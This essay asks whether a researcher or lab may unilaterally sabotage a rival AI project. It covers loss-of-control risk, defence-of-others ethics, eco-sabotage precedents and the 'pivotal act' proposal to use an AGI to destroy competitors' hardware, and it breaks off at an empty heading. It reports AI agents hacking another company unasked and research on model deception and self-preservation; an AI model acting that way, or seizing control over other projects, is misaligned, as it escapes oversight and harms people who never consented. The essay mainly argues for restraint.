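# Acting alone to stop a dangerous AI project: when an AI researcher should intervene, if ever, and how far to trust one's own judgement

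## The choice facing a researcher who thinks another project is dangerous

Unilateral intervention against an artificial intelligence (AI) project means trying to stop or damage another group's work on one's own judgement, without authority from law or an agreed group decision. Whether this could ever be right is a question mainly about frontier labs, the companies and institutes that build the most capable AI systems of their time. Some of these labs are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most intellectual work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Some of the people building these systems believe the result could kill everyone. A great deal might seem permissible to prevent that if they are right, but a mistaken belief of this kind could lead a conscientious person to commit a serious crime.

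In a hypothetical case, a developer at one frontier lab, lab A, concludes that the next system a competitor, lab B, is training will be beyond anyone's control once it is running. The developer knows the published research, has watched lab A's own models misbehave in testing, and has heard something of lab B's plans from former colleagues. Lab B's staff disagree. They have read the same research, know their own system far better than an outsider can, and expect their safeguards to hold. Both sides are competent and acting in good faith. The developer has some way of interfering with lab B's work, and no court or agency has told lab B to stop.

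### Why the two labs can disagree

"Beyond control" here refers to what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls loss of control, which covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, gives three reasons to take this seriously. First, it is possible to build a machine vastly better than people at whatever it takes to seize power, since evolution did not bring us near the ceiling of intelligence and thinking does not seem to need a biological brain. Second, such a machine may come fairly soon. Third, unless its makers align its goals with human values, it may develop quite different goals and put them before human welfare. The third claim relies on the observation that self-preservation and resources are useful for nearly any goal, so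 a capable system could resist correction even if nobody intended it to. Anthropic, itself a frontier lab, wrote in *When AI builds itself* that AI able to build its own successors might raise the risk of humans losing control.

Sceptics reject different steps of the argument. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is "a science-fiction term". In the Berkman Klein Center's (2025) summary of their view, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a normal technology, like electricity. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects superintelligence eventually and takes many AI risks seriously. But Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, finds no convincing account of how a hostile superintelligence would kill every human being. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests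 on Three Unsettled Questions*, thinks neither camp's confidence is justified. Nobody yet knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what governments and engineers will have done before such a system exists.

Events have not settled the matter either. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, cited incidents of this kind as grounds for alarm because the models had hacked into real companies without being asked to. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta, drew the opposite lesson in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, and blamed badly designed containment. The research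 literature gives lab A's developer some support but no proof. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and rated the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control, and covers models only up to mid-2025. None of the studies scored high on whether its findings would carry over to real deployment.

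So people rely on estimates. In a 2023 survey that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) uses for comparison, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The audience at the public event, a self-selected group at Harvard, gave a mean of 50.5% beforehand, which suggests that the estimates a person hears can depend heavily on who they talk to.

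Researchers who agree on the risk may still act differently. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, reported in Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, but stayed in his job. Part of the difference is how much risk each person will accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this a person's "Faust parameter" and sets his own at 2%, because advanced AI might also save humanity from other dangers. Häggström replies that the risks add up across releases, so that after 35 releases at 2% each, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. Because people tolerate different levels of risk, Lab B's staff might accept the developer's figures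 and still go ahead.

### The responses, in order of force

The developer has more options than silence and sabotage. The table gives the usual legal position, which varies between countries.

| Response | Is it lawful? | Can it be undone? | Who bears the cost of a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private argument | Yes, within duties of confidentiality | Yes | The developer, in time and standing |
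| Refusal to help | Usually, though an employer may dismiss the person | Yes | The developer and the employer |
| Resignation | Yes | In part; the old post may be gone | Mostly the developer |
| Public warning | Usually, within the law on secrets and defamation | In part; corrections travel badly | The developer, lab B, and a public alarmed for nothing |
| Disclosure to authorities | Generally, and sometimes with legal protection from retaliation | Largely; an agency can close its inquiry | The developer, lab B and the agency |
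| Covert obstruction | Commonly a breach of contract, and sometimes a crime | In part, once someone finds it | Colleagues and users who relied on the work |
| Disabling a system | No, without authority | Often, at the price of lost time | Lab B and everyone who depends on the system |
| Destroying equipment | No | Only by rebuilding | Lab B, its suppliers and people nearby |
| Attacking people | No | No | The victims and their families |

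Intervention becomes unilateral once the researcher covertly obstructs the other project. Milder steps are open, or at least honest, and leave the other lab free to respond. Covert obstruction and anything more forceful take the decision out of that lab's hands. They also shift the harm of a mistake onto other people. Someone who resigns over a false alarm mainly harms their own career, while someone who destroys a data centre over one harms people who had no say. More forceful actions are not always harder to reverse, however. A disabled system may be running again within days, whereas a career or a reputation can take years to mend.

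Refusal, resignation and covert obstruction are chiefly options for people inside the dangerous project. A developer at lab A can refuse to share tools with lab B, or leave the race altogether, but neither act halts lab B's training run. Staff at the dangerous project can be tempted to stay and obstruct it. The forum post *OpenAI employees* urged that company's staff to stop doing good work. An employee who openly declines a task leaves managers free to reassign it, whereas one who pretends to do it deceives colleagues and, if the system has safety functions, may neglect work that keeps people safe.

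Even the lawful options carry risks for others. Marcus argues that a decade of warnings about extinction has made the frontier companies richer, because investors respond to each warning with more money. If so, a public warning could speed up the project it targets. The danger at the far end of the table is real, as the 2026 attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, showed.

### Individual, lab and state

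Arguments about stopping AI projects often fail to distinguish between different kinds of actor. A developer acting as a private person needs nobody's agreement and is personally liable under criminal law. Lab A, the company that employs the developer, has far more money, lawyers and engineers, and perhaps an advanced AI system of its own. Its directors can at least overrule one another. But the company has no more right than its employee to break into lab B, and it has a commercial motive to see lab B fail, as does a developer who owns shares in lab A.

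A state, unlike a developer, can legislate, inspect, seize property and prosecute at home, and doing so under its own laws is not unilateral intervention in the sense used here. Against a project in another country, it can use diplomacy, sanctions and, within the narrow limits of international law, force. If it attacked a foreign data centre without a treaty or international mandate, its situation would be much closer to the developer's, with far larger consequences.

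Some of the most drastic proposals call for action only by states. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that any superintelligence made with current methods would kill everyone. As Kraus notes, they propose an international treaty to monitor advanced chips and shut down the research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) likewise holds that halting the race would require coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. A reader can fully accept such a proposal and still deny that a private person may enforce it before states have adopted it.

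The word "unilateral" is confusing because it can describe either slowing one's own work or stopping someone else's. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than a thousand employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They observed that each company and country is under competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. They meant a lab slowing its own work, which needs no one's permission, unlike stopping a competitor's.

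Authority also comes in degrees. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, advises people facing high-risk decisions to seek authority as broad and legitimate as circumstances allow. He points out that Congress was mostly not told about the Manhattan Project. The project was part of the government, but that alone did not give it a broad mandate.

### Two ways to be wrong

The developer can stop a harmless project or let a lethal one continue. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and judged ignition very unlikely, though they wrote in their report that further work was "highly desirable". The test went ahead without igniting the atmosphere. Häggström uses the story to criticise those in charge, who could not be certain of what we now know. But it is an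 equally strong argument against an imaginary saboteur at the test site, who could have cited the same uncertainty and would have been wrong about the physics.

Sparing a lethal project is so much the worse error that it may seem to settle the question. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if nobody intervenes, *q* the chance if the developer does, *L* the loss in a catastrophe, and *C* the harm that the intervention does in any case. Expected value then favours intervention when

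(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*.

If we count only the eight billion people now alive, a gap of one in a million between *p* and *q* amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and by that measure nearly any act of sabotage would be justified. Häggström does the same calculation for the release of a single AI product, but he warns that it comes close to Pascal's Wager, the argument that a large enough prize justifies a bet at almost any odds. He declines to rest a moral prohibition on it alone. The calculation can also count against sabotage. If an attack made lab B's successor more secretive and raised the danger by one in a million, the expected loss would be 8,000 lives. Informed estimates of *p* range from near zero to above one half, so the developer cannot tell whether an attack would raise or lower the danger by so small an amount.

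Governments face the same pair of errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this an "evidence dilemma", because acting early on thin evidence may be useless or harmful, while waiting may leave society exposed. One way out is to assign the burden of proof. Häggström puts it on AI developers, who should have to show before release that the risk is small. That seems right as a demand on lab B, but the reason for it, that people should not endanger others on an unproven judgement, also applies to anyone who proposes to wreck lab B's machines.

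### What a lone actor lacks

Courts and regulators make both errors too, but they have procedures for catching them that the developer lacks. A court hears lab B's side before it rules. A regulator with the right powers can demand lab B's test results. Labs keep much of what they know about their systems proprietary, so the developer at lab A may not know that lab B found and fixed the same flaw months ago. Lab B can appeal a ruling against it. The judge or official gives reasons under their own name, and can face reversal or removal if those reasons are bad.

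Sabotage usually depends on secrecy, which removes these checks. A researcher who asks lab B for its evidence, or consults widely among colleagues who might object, risks revealing the plan. Mistakes can then be corrected only after the damage is done. An AI system would not supply the missing second opinion either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the researchers' survey question. Almost all the models named loss of control as the most likely cause of disaster, but these were not independent judgements, since they probably echo the training data, including published expert polls.

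The developer can fairly reply that lab B is also deciding for everyone without their consent, and that if no agency has the power to stop lab B, insisting on due process protects only lab B. Häggström takes the complaint about consent seriously, but he recognizes that requiring each person's consent can't be the remedy, because giving everyone a veto would prohibit any project that affects many people. He looks instead to democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. A developer who sabotages lab B claims the same individual veto that this reasoning rules out. The developer's reply is therefore a strong reason to create an agency with the power to stop lab B, but a much weaker reason for the developer to act in its place.

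### The positions and the questions that divide them

There are six positions on what the researcher should do. The first is that destroying a lethal project counts as defence of others, comparable to using force against an attacker. The second is that a careful lab should use its own advanced AI to shut down all the other projects, in what proponents call a pivotal act. The third is a statistical argument for restraint, based on the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning agents can act alone, the agent with the most extreme estimate decides the outcome. The fourth is that researchers should keep firm rules against such acts even when their own reasoning favours an exception, because that reasoning may be corrupt. The fifth is that only the law and states may use force. The sixth is that researchers should limit themselves to persuasion, refusal and disclosure.

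Three questions of fact divide them:

1. How often are judgements like the developer's wrong?
2. Would stopping lab B lower the danger, or would someone else soon do the same work?
3. What would an attack do to the trust and cooperation that any later effort at safety would need?

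## The view that destroying a dangerous project can be justified as defence of others

Most people accept that a bystander may break an attacker's weapon to save the victim. All but strict pacifists also allow the bystander to kill the attacker if nothing less would work. Wrecking a machine is much less serious than killing a person. So if lab B's next system really would kill everyone, it is hard to see why the developer at lab A should have to leave lab B's computers alone when a bystander may kill to save one life.

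Some critics of the industry already talk in these terms. "Essentially, these companies have put a gun to all of our heads," the AI researcher David Krueger said at a press conference described in Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ last year* (2026). Krueger was urging people to take non-violent action, but anyone who takes the comparison literally will ask whether force could also be justified as defence of others.

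### Liability and lesser evil

Harming someone in defence of another can be permissible for two different reasons, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) distinguishes with two cases. In the first, a jealous man is trying to murder his rival, who can survive only by killing him. The attacker has no right against being killed in that situation, so the rival does not wrong him. Philosophers call the attacker liable to the harm. In the second, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an engineer can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. The workman has done nothing to lose his rights, so if the engineer may divert the trolley, it is only because doing so prevents a far greater harm. This is called a lesser-evil justification.

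A liable attacker has no right to complain, claim compensation or fight back. The workman's family can claim compensation, and some philosophers think the workman may use force to save himself. A lesser-evil justification also needs more than a small net gain, because it overrides a right that the person still has.

An attack on lab B would probably need both kinds of justification. Lab B's owners may be liable to lose their machines, but the same data centre might also hold records for a hospital, whose patients would be in the workman's position.

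Defence has limits even against a liable attacker. The harm must be proportionate, so one may not kill someone to avoid a slap. It must also be necessary, so one may not kill if breaking the attacker's arm would work just as well. Writers on defence commonly add that the force must have a reasonable chance of success, and some also require the threat to be imminent.

### Two arguments for sabotage on behalf of the climate

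The closest worked-out versions of the argument concern sabotage over oil and whaling. Manson (2024), in *Eco-sabotage as Defensive Activism*, argues that destroying property to protect people or animals can literally be an act of defence, like destroying an attacker's weapon. He adapts his conditions from just war theory, which deals with when war is permissible. The saboteur must have a just cause and a reasonable chance of success, act proportionately and only when necessary, and never target people. Manson also takes seriously the objection that sabotage coerces fellow citizens who settled the matter through fair procedures. He therefore requires the saboteur to appeal to a value that nobody may reject, such as the basic human right to life, rather than to a private moral view.

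Manson applies these conditions to Jessica Reznicek and Ruby Montoya, who in 2017 claimed responsibility for burning machinery and damaging the Dakota Access oil pipeline in the United States. They caused about $6 million of damage, delayed the oil by about two months, and received prison sentences of eight and six years. They had already tried public hearings, petitions, boycotts and hunger strikes, which helps their case on necessity. Manson thinks one can make a case for them, but not a straightforward one, because it depends on showing that the delay protected anybody. He prefers the example of the Valve Turners, five activists who in 2016 warned the operators of four pipelines carrying Canadian oil and then closed the emergency valves, destroying only some chains.

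Manson's whaling case concerns the Sea Shepherd Conservation Society, which claims to have sunk at least ten whaling ships and has never killed anyone. Despite a 1986 moratorium, Japan had continued whaling in the name of research in waters the International Whaling Commission had declared a sanctuary. Since diplomacy had failed, Manson finds it plausible that the sabotage was necessary.

Arridge (2023), in *Should We Blow Up a Pipeline?*, puts more weight on the guilt of the target. He argues that certain companies contribute enormously to climate change and are culpable because they have long known about the harm and could have avoided it. People who culpably and wrongly harm others become liable to effective and proportionate defensive harm, which victims or others acting for them may inflict. Destroying a polluter's property can be both effective and proportionate, so it can have a *pro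 tanto* justification, meaning one that other considerations may outweigh. Arridge discusses three such considerations: danger to bystanders, a backlash against the climate movement, and higher fuel prices for the poor.

The developer at lab A has weaker grounds for acting than any of these activists. Sea Shepherd could cite international decisions that the whalers were flouting, but lab B is not defying any order. Arridge can rely on settled climate science. The developer's cause does pass Manson's test of public justification, since nearly everyone values human survival. But the two labs disagree about what a machine will do, and a person can coerce fellow citizens on the basis of an eccentric factual belief just as easily as on the basis of an eccentric value.

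### Being right and having good evidence

An act can be permissible given the evidence a person had but impermissible given the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. A homeowner hears on the news that a murderer has escaped from the local prison. The murderer's innocent twin, whose car has broken down, rings her doorbell. Mistaking him for the murderer, she takes aim with a shotgun. Her evidence supports her belief and she is not to blame, but she is about to kill an innocent man.

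McMahan and others hold that the homeowner is still liable, because she is responsible for a threat to someone who has done nothing to deserve it. The twin, or anyone else, may therefore use force to stop her. If they are right, a developer who attacks a harmless project is in the same position. Lab B's guards may use force to stop the attack, and the developer would have no grounds for complaint, however careful the reasoning behind it. How often such judgements are wrong therefore matters directly to the defensive argument.

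The homeowner at least has strong evidence of a threat. Suppose the developer puts the chance of catastrophe from lab B at 5%, the median that AI researchers gave for AI in general in the 2023 survey. The developer then believes there is a 95% chance that the people under attack threaten nobody. Very few of us would let the homeowner shoot on a 5% chance of a threat. If the developer may act on one, it must be because so many lives are at stake, which is a lesser-evil justification.

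### Whether sincere engineers are liable

Lab B's engineers believe that their safeguards will hold. If they are mistaken, whether their sincerity protects them depends on what makes a person liable to defensive harm. Kimberly Ferzan ties liability to blame, so engineers who took reasonable care would keep their rights. Judith Jarvis Thomson held that posing the threat is enough, so that even someone blown down a well by the wind is liable if they would land on a person trapped at the bottom.

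McMahan's position lies between these. He imagines a careful driver with a well-maintained car who loses control through no fault of her own and will kill a pedestrian unless the pedestrian destroys the car. He thinks she is liable because she chose an activity that she knew carried some risk. But he thinks a man whose phone a terrorist has secretly wired to a bomb isn't liable when he makes a call, because the man had no reason to suspect anything. Lab B's engineers look more like the driver, since they have read the warnings and gone ahead.

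Jonathan Quong disagrees about the driver. He argues that careful driving benefits everyone enough to be a justified practice despite its dangers, so we have no right that other people refrain from it. The engineers could make the same claim for AI research only by assuming that the benefits of building such systems are worth the risk, which is much of what the two labs are arguing about.

Arridge argues that oil companies can't excuse themselves by pleading ignorance, because robust climate science is so easy to find that their ignorance would itself be culpable. This argument doesn't apply well to lab B, because the evidence for loss of control is much thinner, and a competent engineer can read it and remain unconvinced. It would apply better if lab B had refused to run obvious tests or had hidden the results.

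If the danger is real, the engineers are liable to some harm on both McMahan's view and Thomson's, and losing machines is mild compared with the harm the engineers threaten. On Ferzan's view they are not liable, but the developer can still claim that destroying the machines is the lesser evil and accept a duty to compensate. The engineers' sincerity does little to protect their equipment but more to protect the engineers themselves, since several philosophers, including McMahan, hold that a blameless person is liable to less harm than a guilty one.

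### Proportionality when the harm is extinction

Proportionality normally rules out many acts. Manson thinks a saboteur must weigh the risks of turning the public against the cause, encouraging worse people to imitate the act, and giving governments an excuse to restrict civil liberties. These risks are serious when the benefit is delaying one pipeline, but they seem almost negligible when eight billion lives are at stake.

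Suppose that an attack on lab B would kill one bystander. Suppose also that a lesser-evil justification requires saving a hundred lives for each one taken, which is much stricter than the five to one of the trolley case. If we compare expected deaths, the attack passes so long as it lowers the chance of extinction by one in 80 million:

8,000,000,000 × 1/80,000,000 = 100.

The philosopher Jonathan Parry has argued that a defender may not count benefits to people who validly refuse protection. Excluding them barely changes the result, since the threshold would rise only to one in 40 million if half of humanity preferred to gamble on AI.

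A supporter of intervention can accept this result, on the grounds that extinction is that bad and a test that compares harms ought to reflect it. But the test then permits too much. It would also permit an attack on lab A, which is training similar systems, and an attack on the developer by someone who thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that sabotage would set off a more reckless race.

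The test can also apply to attacks on people. Manson gives two main reasons for sparing them. One is that killing would be disproportionate, which fails once the stakes are high enough. The other is that killing is almost never necessary, because environmental harm nearly always passes through some object that the saboteur can target instead. This second reason is weaker for AI than for pipelines, since engineers who lose a data centre still know how to build the system and may have copies of it elsewhere. Manson says that if nothing separated attacks on property from attacks on people, eco-sabotage would never be permissible, because the theory would legitimize murder. A defender of AI sabotage who relies on extinction-level stakes therefore needs some other reason to spare the engineers, such as a right that holds however many lives are at stake.

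It seems better to conclude that proportionality has stopped working as a check than that the developer has satisfied it. One fix would be to ignore dangers below some minimum probability. McMahan's treatment of the man with the wired phone has a similar effect, and critics object that the driver's risk is only slightly larger than the caller's, so a small difference in foreseeability decides who may be killed. Any cut-off is open to the same objection. The other fix is to take into account that an attack could also raise the danger. The eight billion lives then count on both sides, and their number no longer settles whether the attack is justified. The remaining questions are whether the attack would lower the danger at all, and whether something less harmful would lower it as much.

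### Necessity and imminence

Whether harm is necessary depends partly on how likely each option is to work. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a victim can kill an attacker, with a 90% chance of surviving, or break the attacker's arm, with a 10% chance. Killing seems necessary there, but it might not be if breaking the arm offered a 70% chance. The developer has to compare sabotage with telling a regulator, a journalist or lab B's own safety staff in the same way, but without percentages like these.

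Manson makes sabotage a last resort, to be considered after legal means and, ideally, civil disobedience. Arridge thinks strict necessity, which allows only the least harmful means of defence, is unfair to victims. He imagines an attacker so ticklish that a feather would stop him. A victim who couldn't have known this is allowed to hit him instead. Arridge therefore requires only that the defence be effective, judged partly by what the defender could know and how likely it was to work. He accepts that this could permit sabotage even where a long peaceful campaign would have succeeded.

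Arridge's rule would be very permissive in the AI case, where treaties are slow and uncertain, but his example supports a narrower rule. The victim in the street has seconds to act and cannot know about the feather, whereas the developer knows that regulators and journalists exist and has time to approach them.

Whether an act meets the necessity condition can also depend on what the person did earlier. Someone who throws away a stun gun and then has to shoot an attacker has arguably not met it. A developer who kept quiet for a year, and now finds that only sabotage would work in time, is in a similar position. Some philosophers would widen the comparison to include any less harmful way of doing as much good. If slowing lab A's own training run would reduce the overall danger as much as sabotage would, the developer should be arguing for that with colleagues instead of attacking competitors.

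Imminence matters mainly as evidence that there is no time for anything else, and Manson treats it as part of necessity. It fits AI badly because a system that is visibly about to do something terrible may already be impossible to stop. A supporter of sabotage can reasonably argue that the relevant moment is the last chance to act, even if the harm is months away. But nobody knows when that last chance will come, or which training run, if any, would produce the feared system. A developer afraid of missing it has a reason to act early, when lawful alternatives are also most numerous.

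### Chance of success

Manson finds the pipeline case hardest on the question of whether the sabotage was futile, because "futile defense is no defense at all." The campaign group Stop Fossil Fuels estimated that Reznicek and Montoya had held back 30 million barrels of oil, but the damage came to less than a sixth of 1% of the pipeline's budget, and insurers probably covered it. Manson answers that one act need not stop climate change alone and can form part of a longer strategy. He gives the example of the Valve Turners, who planned to defend themselves in court and set a legal precedent.

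Each barrel of oil burned adds a little to the harm from climate change, so leaving oil in the ground permanently prevents some of that harm. The catastrophe that lab A's developer fears would either happen or not, so a two-month delay at lab B could not prevent part of it. With other labs carrying on, the delay would help only if somebody used the time, for example to complete a missing safeguard or pass a law. A secret attack by one person is poorly suited to this strategy because the strategy depends on other people using the time, and they cannot plan around an attack they don't know is coming.

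Arridge suggests that sabotage could succeed indirectly, if the prospect of it makes investors wary of building more polluting equipment. Attacks on AI projects might deter investment or just move it to better-guarded sites, and judging which is more likely requires evidence about past attempts to stop technologies.

Some philosophers think defensive force can be justified even when it cannot succeed. They say a man surrounded by killers may shoot one or two of them before he dies, to assert his honour or to protest against the wrong. This argument offers little support to the developer, whose whole reason for acting is to keep people alive.

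### The necessity defence in court

The necessity defence, a legal version of the argument, excuses illegal conduct committed to prevent a more serious harm. Climate activists have had some success with it. Manson cites the Kingsnorth Six, who damaged a British coal power station and successfully argued in 2008 that burning coal would cause greater damage to property around the world. The Valve Turners won permission to use the defence in only one of their four cases, in Minnesota. The prosecutor appealed and lost, but the trial judge then acquitted the activists before their lawyers could present the defence.

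At least one prosecution for obstructing an AI company has raised the issue. On 22 February 2025, members of the protest group Stop AI, including Wynd Kaufmyn, blockaded OpenAI's headquarters. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, the protesters chained and locked the front door and sat in front of it. They refused to move after police told them they could continue on the public pavement a few feet away.

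Before the trial, Gazetteer SF reported that Kaufmyn's lawyer would seek to argue necessity. The lawyer had also subpoenaed Sam Altman to testify, but the court quashed the subpoena. In June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn on four counts, including trespass and unlawful assembly. According to Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026), Kaufmyn was sentenced to 14 days and would serve about a week. The Israeli news site ynet reported in *"הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026) that the jury was not convinced Kaufmyn's fears justified breaking the law. However, the District Attorney's announcement does not mention necessity, and a guilty verdict alone doesn't show whether the judge let the jury consider that defence.

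Kaufmyn's case would have been difficult anyway. The protesters could lawfully have delivered the same warning a few steps away, and locking the office door would not have interrupted a training run. Even a judge who shared their fears might have struggled to see what harm the blockade prevented.

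## The view that a careful lab should use advanced AI to shut down the others

The developer at lab A would struggle to show that sabotaging lab B would save anyone, largely because every other lab would keep working. A pivotal act would avoid this difficulty, because lab A would use an AGI it trusted to stop all the other projects at once. The actor would be a company instead of one employee, and its tool would be far more capable than any human saboteur, but the intervention would still be unilateral.

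### Where the idea comes from

Yudkowsky introduced the term "pivotal act" and wrote it up in 2015 for Arbital, an online reference site. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* recounts that he defined it as covering actions "that will make a large positive difference a billion years later" and warned readers not to use it more broadly. Curing cancer would not qualify, because it would leave the danger from AI unchanged. The term spread after 2021, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, published a series of conversations about AI risk. In practice, people mostly use it to mean forcibly ending every other AGI project.

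A 2017 fundraising appeal by MIRI gives the reasoning behind this view, working backwards from a good future. Humanity would need a long stable period to decide what it wants. Before that, somebody would have to end the "acute risk period", in which a badly made AGI could cause a catastrophe. MIRI thought the most likely way to do this was with new technology that an AGI had helped develop. It therefore hoped for an aligned AGI with only the abilities this job required, since every extra ability would make alignment harder. The builders would need a large lead, tight security, trustworthy leadership and a commitment to the common good, and MIRI believed that no existing project met all its conditions. Some readers took this for MIRI's own plan, but *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* explained that MIRI was not trying to build AGI and was describing what it would be least surprised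 to see if things went well.

Yudkowsky (2022) argues the point more bluntly in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. Suitable chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so Yudkowsky estimates that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. If the leaders all hold back, they only postpone the problem. Building something weak and safe doesn't help either, because it doesn't stop a competitor from destroying the world six months later. Yudkowsky concludes that whoever has AGI first must use it for something drastic while few others have it.

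The list's example is "burn all GPUs", the graphics processing units on which developers train AI. Yudkowsky did not offer this as a plan. Finding and destroying chips all over the world would be a needlessly difficult task to give an AI, and he called the example "a mild overestimate" of the power a real pivotal act would need. He chose it because he thought any act that would work was too far outside respectable politics to discuss, and he could honestly say he did not advocate this one.

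Yudkowsky also uses the example to argue that any AI capable of a pivotal act would be dangerous to run. He thinks researchers are not on course to align such a system in time. Someone can therefore accept everything in the list and still think that no existing lab should attempt a pivotal act.

### The argument in three steps

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, published a detailed criticism in 2022. Critch had heard the argument from dozens of people. Some of them were joking, but at least a dozen were serious. He sets it out roughly as follows:

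1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully with human values.
2. If the first group to build AGI does so safely but allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

Critch accepts both premises with one change. He would say that the *world* allows other projects to continue, where the argument says that the first *group* does. The first group may have to use force if only it can stop the others, but if the world can stop them, the group can try to persuade the world to do so instead.

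Critch thinks the argument overlooks the option of getting help from outsiders. Before a lab reaches AGI, it will probably develop other capabilities that surprise people. It can show these to influential and neutral outsiders who had not believed them possible, and those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. The lab does not have to do all the work, or make all the judgements, by itself at the last minute.

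This shows that the conclusion does not follow from the premises, but not that the outsiders would act, or act in time. Most of the later dispute is about whether they would.

### What the intention does before anyone acts

Critch's other objections concern the years in which a lab is only planning a pivotal act. Critch argues that such a lab must hire people willing to take a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. These people will find it hard to collaborate in good faith with other institutions, which will become less willing to work with or support them.

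Trust inside the lab would suffer too. A large team cannot keep up the feeling of "us against the world" that a small one can, because people stop knowing each other and some leave. A new employee who voices an ordinary doubt may look like a potential defector. Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, adds that the chief executive would have reason to worry that developers willing to break into other companies for the greater good might also steal a copy of the AGI and use it against their own employer.

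Third, the team loses restraint. If it ever obtains a powerful system, its members will feel pressure to "finally make a difference" before competitors can shut them down or defend themselves. Critch expects this to lead to rash acts that increase the danger.

The plan may also make competitors less careful. Staff change jobs, so lab B is likely to learn that lab A means to disable everyone else's machines once it can. Lab B's engineers may then fear for their own safety, since an attack on hardware can go wrong and injure people. They will also expect the loser of the race to have no further say over how anyone builds AGI. If they had planned to spend another three months testing their safeguards, they now have a reason to skip the tests, because finishing second would mean losing the lab. On this account, lab A's plan makes the catastrophe more likely even if lab A never carries it out.

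One reader of Critch's essay objected that labs already have so many reasons to race that the fear of being shut down by a rival hardly matters. That is a fair point about the size of the effect, but a company that loses a commercial race can usually still sell a second-best product, whereas here it would lose its machines. Nobody has measured how much difference this would make, and there is little to measure because no leading lab has announced such a plan.

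The blogger Scott Alexander proposed a compromise in which nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but a well-meaning team that finds itself able to carry one out perhaps should. A lab that can stop all its competitors should infer from that ability that some of them are close behind, and that regulation has failed, since it did not stop the lab. Alexander thought this norm need not cause a race, because good teams would be equally happy for any other good team to act.

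But a norm that everyone knows about works much like a declared intention. If every conscientious lab is supposed to shut down the rest when it can, lab B still has the same reason to fear lab A. Good teams would also have to recognise each other as good, and labs A and B cannot even agree on whether lab B's safeguards work.

Alexander did worry that a team might act before it was sure of its own AI. He thought ordinary cost-benefit reasoning could deal with this, and asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be systematically biased. One reason seems to be that the people judging whether the AGI is trustworthy would be the people who built it, and they would believe a competitor was about to overtake them.

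### Who should hold the means of emergency shutdown

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable computer hardware quickly, for use against an AGI that has escaped onto the internet or a country that is building one recklessly. Tools that affect only hardware would do less collateral damage than explosives. But he opposes AGI labs planning to build and hold these tools themselves. Apart from the fear and racing, an AGI instructed to invade other people's property is itself dangerous, because it might be deceptive or misaligned in ways its makers have not noticed.

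Yudkowsky answered that getting humanity to develop such a capability was "obviously impossible in real life". In the later essay, Critch suggested that several states and companies might each put part of a shutdown system in place. Yudkowsky objected, asking who would monitor every computer in the world and what violence they would inflict on countries that refused. He wrote that he had talked of burning GPUs "to be frank about these things being scary", and that Critch's alternative sounded milder only because it was vague.

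Yudkowsky is right that shutting down a project in an unwilling country means coercion, whoever does it. Critch's distinction is compatible with this, because courts and voters could still correct a government that shut down lab B by mistake, but could do little about lab A once its AGI had destroyed everyone else's computers.

In the summer of 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, partly in response to the break-in at Hugging Face. The bill would require a modest form of emergency shutdown in which large AI companies must be able to stop running a model, or cut off customers' access to it, on request or in a crisis. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #179 Part 2*, thinks this is obviously worth requiring. But he notes that a company could easily afford the maximum fine of about $20 million a day if the alternative was withdrawing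 its model, so enforcement would depend on court orders. The bill would not give any lab power over another, and it would not reach a foreign project or a system that had already copied itself beyond its owner's control.

### Comparing the two routes

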